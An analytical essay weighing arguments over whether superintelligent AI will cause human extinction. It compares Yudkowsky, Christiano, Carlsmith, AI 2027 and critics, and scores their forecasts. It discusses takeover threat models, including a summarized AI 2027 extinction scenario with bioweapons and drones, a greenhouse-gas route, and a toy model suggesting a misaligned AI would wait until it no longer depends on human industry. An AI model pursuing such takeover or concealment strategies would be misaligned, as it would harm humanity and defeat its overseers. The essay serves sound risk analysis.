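Surviving the three years is evidence about the yearly risk, even though nobody could have observed extinction. Some people object that survival can never be evidence, because anyone who asks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whether the yearly risk was 20% or 0.1%. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. But someone alive at the start of the three years could have written down both probabilities, with no guarantee of being alive at the end. If they survive, they have learned something, and the odds rule applies as usual. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner whose firing squad all miss. The prisoner could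 never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. The objection is stronger when a disaster would have prevented any observers from existing, as a huge asteroid impact early in the history of life might have done. Extinction caused by AI would kill people who already exist and can make predictions about it.

### One try

A direct test would require building a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity could not survive its failure and try again. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call "the gap between before and after" the central difficulty of alignment. Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, while after the gap it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work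 after it, on the first try.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends this claim with examples from space travel and war. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could fix problems after launch by sending software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help with its failing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna. This cut the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact. NASA also lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer leaked and built up in its pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce the flight.

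His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give the French time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. Although French soldiers could learn from lost skirmishes, France could not restart the war with better defences after losing it.

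Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker AI won't teach us enough, because "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, when they can tell which sum is worth stealing. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), an earlier list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that none of the difficulties was impossible to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

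His examples show that competent people can fail when they have only one try, but not how often they do, because he chose cases in which people failed. A commenter under the essay notes that Germany had only one try at invading France in 1940, and its plan worked. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the Moon landing as a complex project that people got right the first time, by learning enough from similar but less dangerous work. He also points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one try at not being fatally poisoned, but poison is very unlikely. Having only one try makes failure worse, but the reasons for expecting failure have to come from elsewhere in the ruin argument, such as the premise that training produces the wrong goals.

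### The case for gradual progress

Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp gap. They say that most technologies develop incrementally and that there are many stages between an agent with no power and one that can take over the world. Microsoft is at one of these stages, since nobody can easily shut it down but it can't wipe out humanity. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent. Eventually the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have seen and corrected problems long before then. They expect the same to happen with AI, pointing out that OpenAI made its language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them in later versions.

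Clara Collier makes a similar argument in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She expects humanity to have more than one chance if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a radical break between present AI and superintelligence, because otherwise researchers could learn useful things from current systems.

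In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Harms (2025) denies that the argument requires AI progress to be discontinuous. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Humanity already has spacecraft and relevant experience, but a failed attempt would kill everyone. He agrees that slow progress would help. But in his view, surviving a failure to align a weaker AI system doesn't give people an extra try at aligning superintelligence, because they have learned from a different and probably easier problem. He also notes that continuous progress can still be fast.

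Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't by itself remove the last, dangerous step. A child grows gradually, but there is still a first day when the child can reach the medicine cupboard. The intermediate stages of genetic engineering help people only if what they learn at one stage still applies at the next.

But the gradualist reply weakens the claim that failure is nearly certain. In a comment under Harms's essay, Collier explained that she thinks gradual progress gives humanity a real chance, though not a guarantee, of safety, and the book would need to rule out that chance. She also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. It might need the results of slow biological experiments, for instance, and its success would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. The one-try claim concerns systems that would win if they tried, so if people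 can keep AI systems from reaching that position, they can survive more than one failure.

Carlsmith makes this condition more precise by asking when AI would first have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single AI agent might have this advantage, or a group might have it if its members worked together. Several agents might also disempower humanity by seeking power separately at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever gaining this advantage, by spreading power widely and improving defences. He expects it to be harder to prevent a group from gaining it, because people may need some superintelligent systems to restrain others, and those systems could join forces.

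### How much carries over

Both sides, then, accept that researchers can learn something from weaker AI and that some failures would be final. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn will still apply to more powerful systems. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the problem as a series of capability levels, each with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which preparation with weaker AI can reduce. If *pᵢ* is the probability of catastrophe at level *i*, given survival until then, the probability of surviving *n* levels is:

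(1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

With ten levels and a 1% risk at each, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all. If preparation fails at one level and the risk there is 80%, the chance falls to about 18%. Small steps are therefore reassuring only if no step is much more dangerous than the ones before it. Yudkowsky expects such a step when AI becomes able to defeat humanity, because a system that reasons well will then have options it never had in any test.

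Researchers could look for signs of this at lower levels of capability. Before a more capable model exists, they could choose a safety method, predict how often it will fail on that model, and check the prediction once the model is built. If their predictions kept coming true, even when models gained new ways to cause harm, that would support Barnett and Collier. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if methods that worked well on one generation repeatedly failed on the next, especially when a model first had something to gain by misbehaving. Upgrades that are small or similar to earlier ones would be a poor test, because both sides expect most methods to keep working after them.

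It would also help to see whether developers can explain the failures they find. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. According to the supplement, AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If developers learned to identify the cause of a failure and correctly predicted which other models would share it, they would learn much more from intermediate failures. They would also need enough time for this work before the next model replaced the one they were studying.

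Researchers could gather evidence on the other part of the dispute, the balance of power, by giving AI agents a realistic but contained opportunity to seize control of a computer network and seeing whether human defenders and other AI systems stopped them. The claim that no single system will ever have a decisive advantage would become more plausible if defences kept up as the agents improved, and less plausible if the systems meant to guard the network began to help the attackers.

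A failed takeover attempt by an AI system would be evidence for both sides. It would show that a system can be capable enough to try but too weak to win, as the gradualists expect. It would also show that the system's developers had failed to align it. But no such test would include a system that could defeat humanity, so people would still have to judge whether one that could would behave like the weaker systems.

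## Why is a detailed scenario easier to refute than the general argument?

People can sometimes predict where a process will end without being able to predict its stages. Yudkowsky often makes this point when critics object that today's AI models don't fit his descriptions. He compares himself to someone who knows where a rocket will land but can't predict its trajectory. "Superintelligence will kill everyone" is a prediction about the endpoint, and nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true. People can check a prediction about the path, such as "AI will do most programming by 2028", when the date arrives.

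Endpoints can be easier to predict than paths. An ice cube in a warm room will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go, because almost every path the molecules could take ends with the ice melted. A guided missile is another example, since it steers back towards its target when wind pushes it off course. An unguided rocket is a poor one, because anyone who can calculate its landing point from its speed and direction can calculate its course from the same figures. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would be like the guided missile because it would be goal-directed and find ways around obstacles. To predict where it would end up, we would need to know what its goal is and how large an obstacle it could overcome, and it would help to observe the early part of its path.

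A LessWrong user who reassessed *AGI Ruin* in 2026 has another answer to the comparison. In this user's view, some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing point, notably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, have predicted the trajectory quite well so far. If so, bystanders who can't do the physics themselves have some reason to think these people understand it better.

### "Sufficiently powerful"

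The reassessment agrees with most of the list in *AGI Ruin* but also criticizes phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence", because the argument depends on them and they don't specify when it applies. AI companies plan to rely on the gradual progress that Barnett and Collier expect. The safety methods that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as the methods for GPT-5.2 do. Whether this plan succeeds depends on how powerful a model companies can build before their methods fail, and a warning about what happens at the limit of intelligence doesn't establish that.

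Defenders reply that the phrases mark real thresholds, even if nobody knows where they are. A commenter under the reassessment suggests that danger may not rise steadily with capability. It may instead stay at zero up to some level and only then start to rise. If *x* is a model's capability relative to that level, the simplest version is:

danger = max(0, *x*)

Suppose capability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month. For the first 50 months the danger is zero, and every safety method seems to work. Then the danger starts to rise, although capability is growing no faster than before.

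It is useful to know that AI would be dangerous above certain thresholds, but we also need to know whether a particular system is above them. The ruin argument's thresholds have a definite meaning if we define them by their effects, as Carlsmith does when he asks whether an AI system could disempower all humans if it tried. But nobody can determine this from a benchmark score. People who say that today's models are below the threshold could at least give a probability that the next generation will be above it. Otherwise their claim is as hard to test as a prediction with no date. The companies' plan has the same weakness unless they say how small a step must be to be safe.

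### Two points out of twenty

Suppose a reader gives existential catastrophe from AI a probability of 20%, and one detailed scenario accounts for 2 of those 20 percentage points. Then critics prove that this scenario can't happen, in a way that has no bearing on any other. The reader has 18 points of catastrophe left, out of the 98 points that remain possible:

(0.20 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.184

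Refuting a scenario that accounts for 2 of the 20 percentage points lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 20% to about 18.4%. The odds rule gives the same answer. If a catastrophe is coming, there is a 90% chance that it will happen some other way, so the scenario's failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Refuting a scenario that accounts for 15 of the 20 points lowers the probability to about 5.9%.

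A detailed scenario usually accounts for only a small share of the total probability of extinction, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this criticism of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that ends with AI killing everyone, and gives it a very small chance of happening as described. The scenario reminds him of an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman called Linda. Many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Vivid details make a story more believable even though they make it less probable, and they can make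 refuting it seem more important than it is.

There are many other scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Refuting one scenario achieves little if the flaw is specific to that scenario. But showing that nobody could spread a pathogen worldwide without detection, for instance, would weaken every scenario that includes this step, so it makes sense to look for steps that many scenarios share.

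### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith split the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems can also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

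| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Developers will be able to build such systems, at an affordable cost, by 2070 | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
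| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising only the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% would more than double the original estimate, to almost 12%.

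The list makes it easier to see which premise a piece of evidence affects. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, because AI has improved so quickly, should raise the product from 5% to about 8% if nothing else changes. Evidence that developers can easily prevent unintended power-seeking would lower the probability of the third premise. People could even see the fourth premise come true before a catastrophe, since they might recover from the trillion dollars of damage it describes.

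Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating risks, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost anything looks unlikely if we divide it into enough stages and give each a moderate probability. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. With a 50% chance at each, his overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. The multiplication was correct, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than we thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start. People tend not to raise the later probabilities enough.

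Something similar could happen with Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, people's defences are probably worse than we now expect. We have to estimate the chance that the damage will grow as if we lived in that world. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as misuse. These are reasons to suspect that 5% is too low, but we can't tell from them by how much. We could check the estimate by dividing up the problem differently and seeing whether the answer is similar.

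### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts with a simpler argument. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" by effect, as capable of threatening humanity's survival. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen.

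In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen because AI improves fairly predictably with more computing power, and because AI systems may help build better ones. The barrier would also have to come early, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons could be dangerous even without superintelligence. Some critics expect a shortage of human-written training data, or think that larger language models won't learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might last for decades, but they are asking about the next few thousand years.

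In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Governments might monitor the specialized chips that AI requires, or people might come to regard the research as taboo, like human cloning. But countries would first have to agree that AI is an existential threat, and each would still benefit from continuing it while the others stopped.

The other two stories allow for extremely powerful AI. In "alignment", the AI's goals prevent it from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues see competition for scarce resources and humanity's own plans to control AI as sources of conflict in this story. In "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could make safeguards reliable enough, because even rare failures add up over thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year,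 humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but humanity dies only if the danger gets through all four. If each slice has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

That is close to Carlsmith's original figure, though partly by luck, since I chose 50% for simplicity. They argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out significant risk. To get the risk below 1% with four equally good slices, each must have at least a 68% chance of working. That figure isn't outrageous for a single slice, but it is harder to defend for oversight in a world where alignment has already failed and competition has kept countries from agreeing on a ban. Yudkowsky's objection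 to multiplying therefore applies here too.

Refuting a survival story can change the estimated risk much more than refuting a disaster scenario, because there are only four survival stories and each accounts for much of the chance of survival. There are many disaster scenarios, and each usually adds only a little to the risk. If we learned that oversight could never work, the risk in this example would double to 12.5%.

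Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. I don't think a list of survival stories can do that by itself, since listing the stories isn't evidence that any of them will fail. But the list lets us ask optimists the question they ask MIRI. Someone who expects humanity to survive should be able to say which story they believe and what would change their mind.

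### AI 2027

Another way to make the claim specific is to give dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story that starts in mid-2025 and includes figures such as benchmark scores and company revenues. In one of its two endings, "race", a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2030. Things go better in the other, "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be as concrete as possible because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", though they knew this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

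When AI 2027 was published, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across all kinds of tasks. But their median dates were later, so they thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer than the scenario suggests.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity in the scenario had moved in the real world, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They combined the scores by category and concluded in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 and few people used them, as predicted.

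The individual results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, while in the scenario the leading companies reached that value in June.
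- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of their model. But their published graph contained an error, and compared with the graph it grew at only 0.66 times the pace.

The total also depends on a judgement about how to combine the scores. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% in February, and the median was 84%. They considered these worse measures and, to their credit, reported the lower figure even though they were grading their own work.

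They treated the shortfall as a delay. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect. The adjustment is reasonable if the scenario is wrong only about speed. But we can't tell from a year of slower progress whether superintelligence will come late or not at all.

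Then their forecasts moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as one if the company that owns it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, because it was unclear what length of task an AI system must complete to count as an automated coder.

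The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest of the group, had put only a 50% chance on it arriving before 2029.

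The result was also unlikely under their model. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. If a rival model had given it 20%, the likelihood ratio would be at least 5 in the rival's favour. They looked for explanations but reached no firm conclusion, so they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimates. Popper worried about this kind of adjustment, but the amended model does make new predictions that could fail. One version gives February 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which can be checked soon. METR's estimate may also be wrong, since METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

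Critics can make dated predictions too. Lunt predicts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that by the end of that year AI research won't be fully automated and AI won't be "meaningfully self-improving". The first prediction is fairly easy to check. The second is vague in the same way as "sufficiently powerful", because Lunt and METR might disagree about whether a speed-up of 1.7 times is meaningful.

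So far these tests have mostly been about the speed of progress, and they provide much less evidence about whether AI will have the wrong goals or be able to kill everyone. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls some of the questions the scenario raises "ultimately irrelevant to the core danger" of rapidly increasing AI power. That may be true, but then correct predictions about those questions wouldn't support the ruin argument either.

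### Could it really kill everyone?

Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone.

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the short passage of *AI 2027* that describes the extinction. In it, the AI wants to cover the land with factories and solar panels, and humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

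Kaveh replies that the physical world doesn't work this way. An AI system can't duplicate global supply chains overnight, because moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time. He also thinks it couldn't prepare a synchronized worldwide attack without someone noticing. He blames the mistake on thinking of the world as a chessboard, where we can be sure that a much better player will beat us even if we don't know how.

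I think Kaveh is right that chess can mislead us, but that doesn't mean we are safe. Even Stockfish would lose to a decent club player if it started without its queen and rooks. Being smarter helps only if you have resources to use, so we need to ask what the AI would have. In *AI 2027*, the AI has spent years building up a robot economy with governments' permission, so it doesn't have to do everything overnight or in secret. Kaveh's objection is stronger against the attack itself, which would still need secrecy.

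How much this weakens the general claim depends on how broadly the objection applies. If it shows only that 2030 is too early, proponents can change the date and keep the rest of the scenario. If it rules out only this particular attack, the estimate of the reader in the earlier example falls from 20% to 18.4%. But Kaveh's point about logistics should apply to any plan that requires a sudden worldwide attack. If such plans accounted for 12 of the reader's 20 percentage points and his argument halved their chance of success, the total would fall to 14%. To lower it much further, he would need to show that slower or more open routes also fail. MIRI can't dismiss all of this as a detail, because its argument includes the premise that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues leave the method of destruction out of their analysis, so it doesn't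 help establish that premise.

An analysis in Scientific American finds that several routes to extinction would each be immensely challenging and that none could happen by accident. On one route, an AI system could make the Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic that people produce every year. The amount of material is therefore not the main obstacle, but the AI would have to organize the production while evading international monitoring. This partly supports Kaveh's general point about detection. It also shows why an objection to one route may not apply to another.

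AI also depends on human industry for its chips and electricity. Korhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, offers a toy model of whether an AI system that attacked humanity would destroy itself too. *H* is human industry, *M* is industry that machines can run alone, and *C* is the computing power available to the AI. Two of the model's three equations are:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H*(1 − *H*) − *D*(*M*)*H*

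d*C*/d*t* = *r*꜀(*S*(*H*, *M*) − *C*)

In the first, human industry recovers at a rate set by *r*ₕ but suffers damage *D* from the AI. In the second, computing power moves towards *S*, the level that human and machine industry can support together. If the AI attacks while *M* is small, *H* falls, *S* falls with it, and the AI eventually loses its computers. If it waits until machines can replace human industry, it may survive. Korhonen chose the values for illustration, so we can't use the model to judge which outcome is more likely. But it suggests that a system that can plan ahead would have a reason to wait. The delay would give people more time to notice the danger, although they might also become more dependent on the AI.

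Even if Kaveh were right that AI will probably never kill everyone, humanity could still permanently lose control over its future. An AI system that needed people to run its mines and power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but also to make sure they couldn't switch it off.

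## How have the predictions made so far turned out?

*AI 2027* is easy to score because it gives dates and figures. Most people in this dispute have instead published essays, which readers remember differently depending on whose side they are on. To treat everyone alike, we can check whether a person made each claim before the event, whether their rivals denied it, and whether it came true. Denial matters because a prediction that everyone shared can't show that one person understands AI better than the rest. Under the odds rule, the likelihood ratio is far from 1 only if the two sides gave the event very different probabilities.

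People most often compare the prediction records of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who also thinks AI could end human control of the future but considers Yudkowsky overconfident.

### Yudkowsky's early claims

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* suggested that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved it. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

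Yudkowsky deserves some credit for imagining the result nineteen years early, when few people took such ideas seriously. But his suggestion wasn't a forecast, because he gave no date or probability, and saying that AI could do something rules nothing out. If mathematicians had proved the hypothesis without AI in 2015, nobody would have counted it against him.

Yudkowsky made a riskier prediction about who would build advanced AI. Christiano (2022) recalls in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, that Yudkowsky often expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against this view in 2008. So far Yudkowsky looks wrong. A few very large companies build the leading models, and they depend on a supply chain that employs hundreds of thousands of people. Christiano also mentions that Yudkowsky lost a bet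 that physicists were wrong about the existence of the Higgs boson.

The ruin argument doesn't depend on the size of the group that builds superintelligence. But the small group Yudkowsky predicted would have had to pull far ahead of everyone else, which is easier to imagine if AI improves in a sudden leap. A large industry that sells each new model lets outsiders study the stages in between. His mistake therefore gives the gradualists some support and is a reason to have less confidence in his picture of how AI develops.

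Yudkowsky's views on self-improvement are harder to judge. Christiano understood him to expect that AI would improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to other fields. If Yudkowsky did predict that order, he was wrong, at least about mathematics, because AI has now proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for over 160 years, and no model has yet gone from human level to superintelligence within days.

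People who were reading Yudkowsky at the time disagree about whether he predicted a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. One of them recalls being asked around 2018 why he doubted a fast takeoff. He answered that he found it completely implausible that an AI system would improve itself within days or months before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable. People now tell him that MIRI never forecast this and that its model just didn't exclude it. He isn't sure whether to believe them, but he knows he would have made bad predictions if he had trusted his own reading of MIRI. Another reader points to a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky was openly undecided about the speed and stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case. That is a sensible way to plan, but if Yudkowsky claims no forecast, he can't take credit for fast progress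 or blame for slow progress.

Progress may still turn out to be very fast. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if this were still two decades away. Nothing has contradicted MIRI's statement so far, but it is so broad that few developments could have contradicted it yet.

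### Refusing to forecast, and betting on the end of the world

In their debates in late 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions about the next few years that the two would disagree on. Yudkowsky mostly declined, and he has often said that people shouldn't expect him to be able to forecast near-term AI progress.

If Yudkowsky's theory really makes no predictions about those years, this isn't dishonest, but it means he can't get credit for how they turned out. Christiano went further and wrote that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would be losing many of them "to people more like me". Nobody can check this because Yudkowsky never made the predictions, so Christiano can't get credit for beating them.

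Christiano gives one example of how this makes predictions hard to score. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful AI system by imitating human thought, because too much of it is hidden. Christiano thought that five years of progress in language models had brought the odds closer to 50-50, but he couldn't tell whether to count the prediction against Yudkowsky. The leading models of 2026 don't settle the question, because they learn first by imitating human writing and then by practising tasks for rewards. Each man can cite one of these stages in support of his view.

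Yudkowsky has made at least one bet with a deadline. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended.

The bet looks as if it puts the chance of doom by 2030 at about 50%, but it says less than that. For Yudkowsky it works like a loan that nobody will collect if humanity is dead. Doubling over 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation:

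2^(1/13) ≈ 1.055

The bet is good evidence that Yudkowsky took the danger seriously in 2017, but it tells us little about how likely he thought extinction was. He wouldn't have had to repay an ordinary bank loan after human extinction either, so if a bank would have lent to him more cheaply, that would have been the better deal whatever probability he gave to extinction.

Soares has made a more explicit prediction. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. He has not been saving for retirement, which is consistent with that estimate. Soares therefore gives people less than a 50% chance of being alive and well in late 2036, while Caplan would presumably give them nearly 100%. If they are, the likelihood ratio will be at least about 2 in Caplan's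 favour. That would count against Soares as a forecaster, but if governments had halted AI in the meantime, it would not be evidence about what superintelligence would have done.

### Christiano's predictions

Christiano's 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin* contains several claims that people can now check, although he wrote it as an objection rather than a forecast. He expected AI to get gradually better at improving itself by doing research much as humans do. It would help in small ways, by generating ideas and spotting problems in them, well before it could double the pace of AI research. He also expected that the first AI systems to transform the economy would be trained on small tasks with quick feedback. Developers would then combine the resulting skills in large projects that would involve many people at first and fewer over time.

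Christiano wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and it describes 2026 well. Companies now train their models by trial and error on huge numbers of short tasks, and the models work alongside people in software engineering and scientific research. Yudkowsky had denied part of this in *AGI Ruin*, where he dismissed the hope that an AI system could practise safe tasks millions of times and then apply its skills to something like building nanotechnology. Christiano replied that nobody was likely to build that kind of system. His account of training therefore passes all three tests, and we can't say the same of anything Yudkowsky wrote about those years.

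Christiano's most important claim for safety is that AI will be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argued that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly accelerate alignment research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is now fairly close to doubling the pace of AI research, so people should soon be able to test his claim.

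Two LessWrong users draw opposite conclusions from the same models about whether AI will help with alignment research. One thinks AI is much worse at the conceptual work that alignment needs than at writing software, because companies train it on tasks that are profitable and easy to grade. The other replies that the published results of automated safety research are already stronger than those of automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments need less computing power and an AI system can try more of them. The first accepts that these results exist but doesn't think this kind of work would align a superintelligence. AI does now help with research, as predicted, but it is still unclear whether it helps with the research that alignment needs, and whether it does so early enough.

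Christiano, who has the better record on gradual progress, is best known for predicting a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This prediction hasn't come true or failed yet, but he has lost confidence in it. An acquaintance who had just spoken to him in spring 2026 said he gave it only a 40% chance. In November, he warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

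### The olympiad bet

The clearest contest between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. In early 2022 they put on record their chances that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, having been built before that olympiad. Christiano said less than 8%, and Yudkowsky said more than 16%.

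Yudkowsky won at the last opportunity, the 2025 olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 there, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Using the two stated limits, the likelihood ratio in favour of Yudkowsky is:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This is called one bit of evidence, because 2 is 2 to the power of 1. If no AI system had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, so he stood to lose much more than he could gain. Still, one bit is not much evidence. A reader who trusted both men equally about AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, before considering the rest of their records. Going from a 20% chance of catastrophe to a 90% chance means multiplying the odds by 36, which would take about five independent wins of this size, all on questions about catastrophe.

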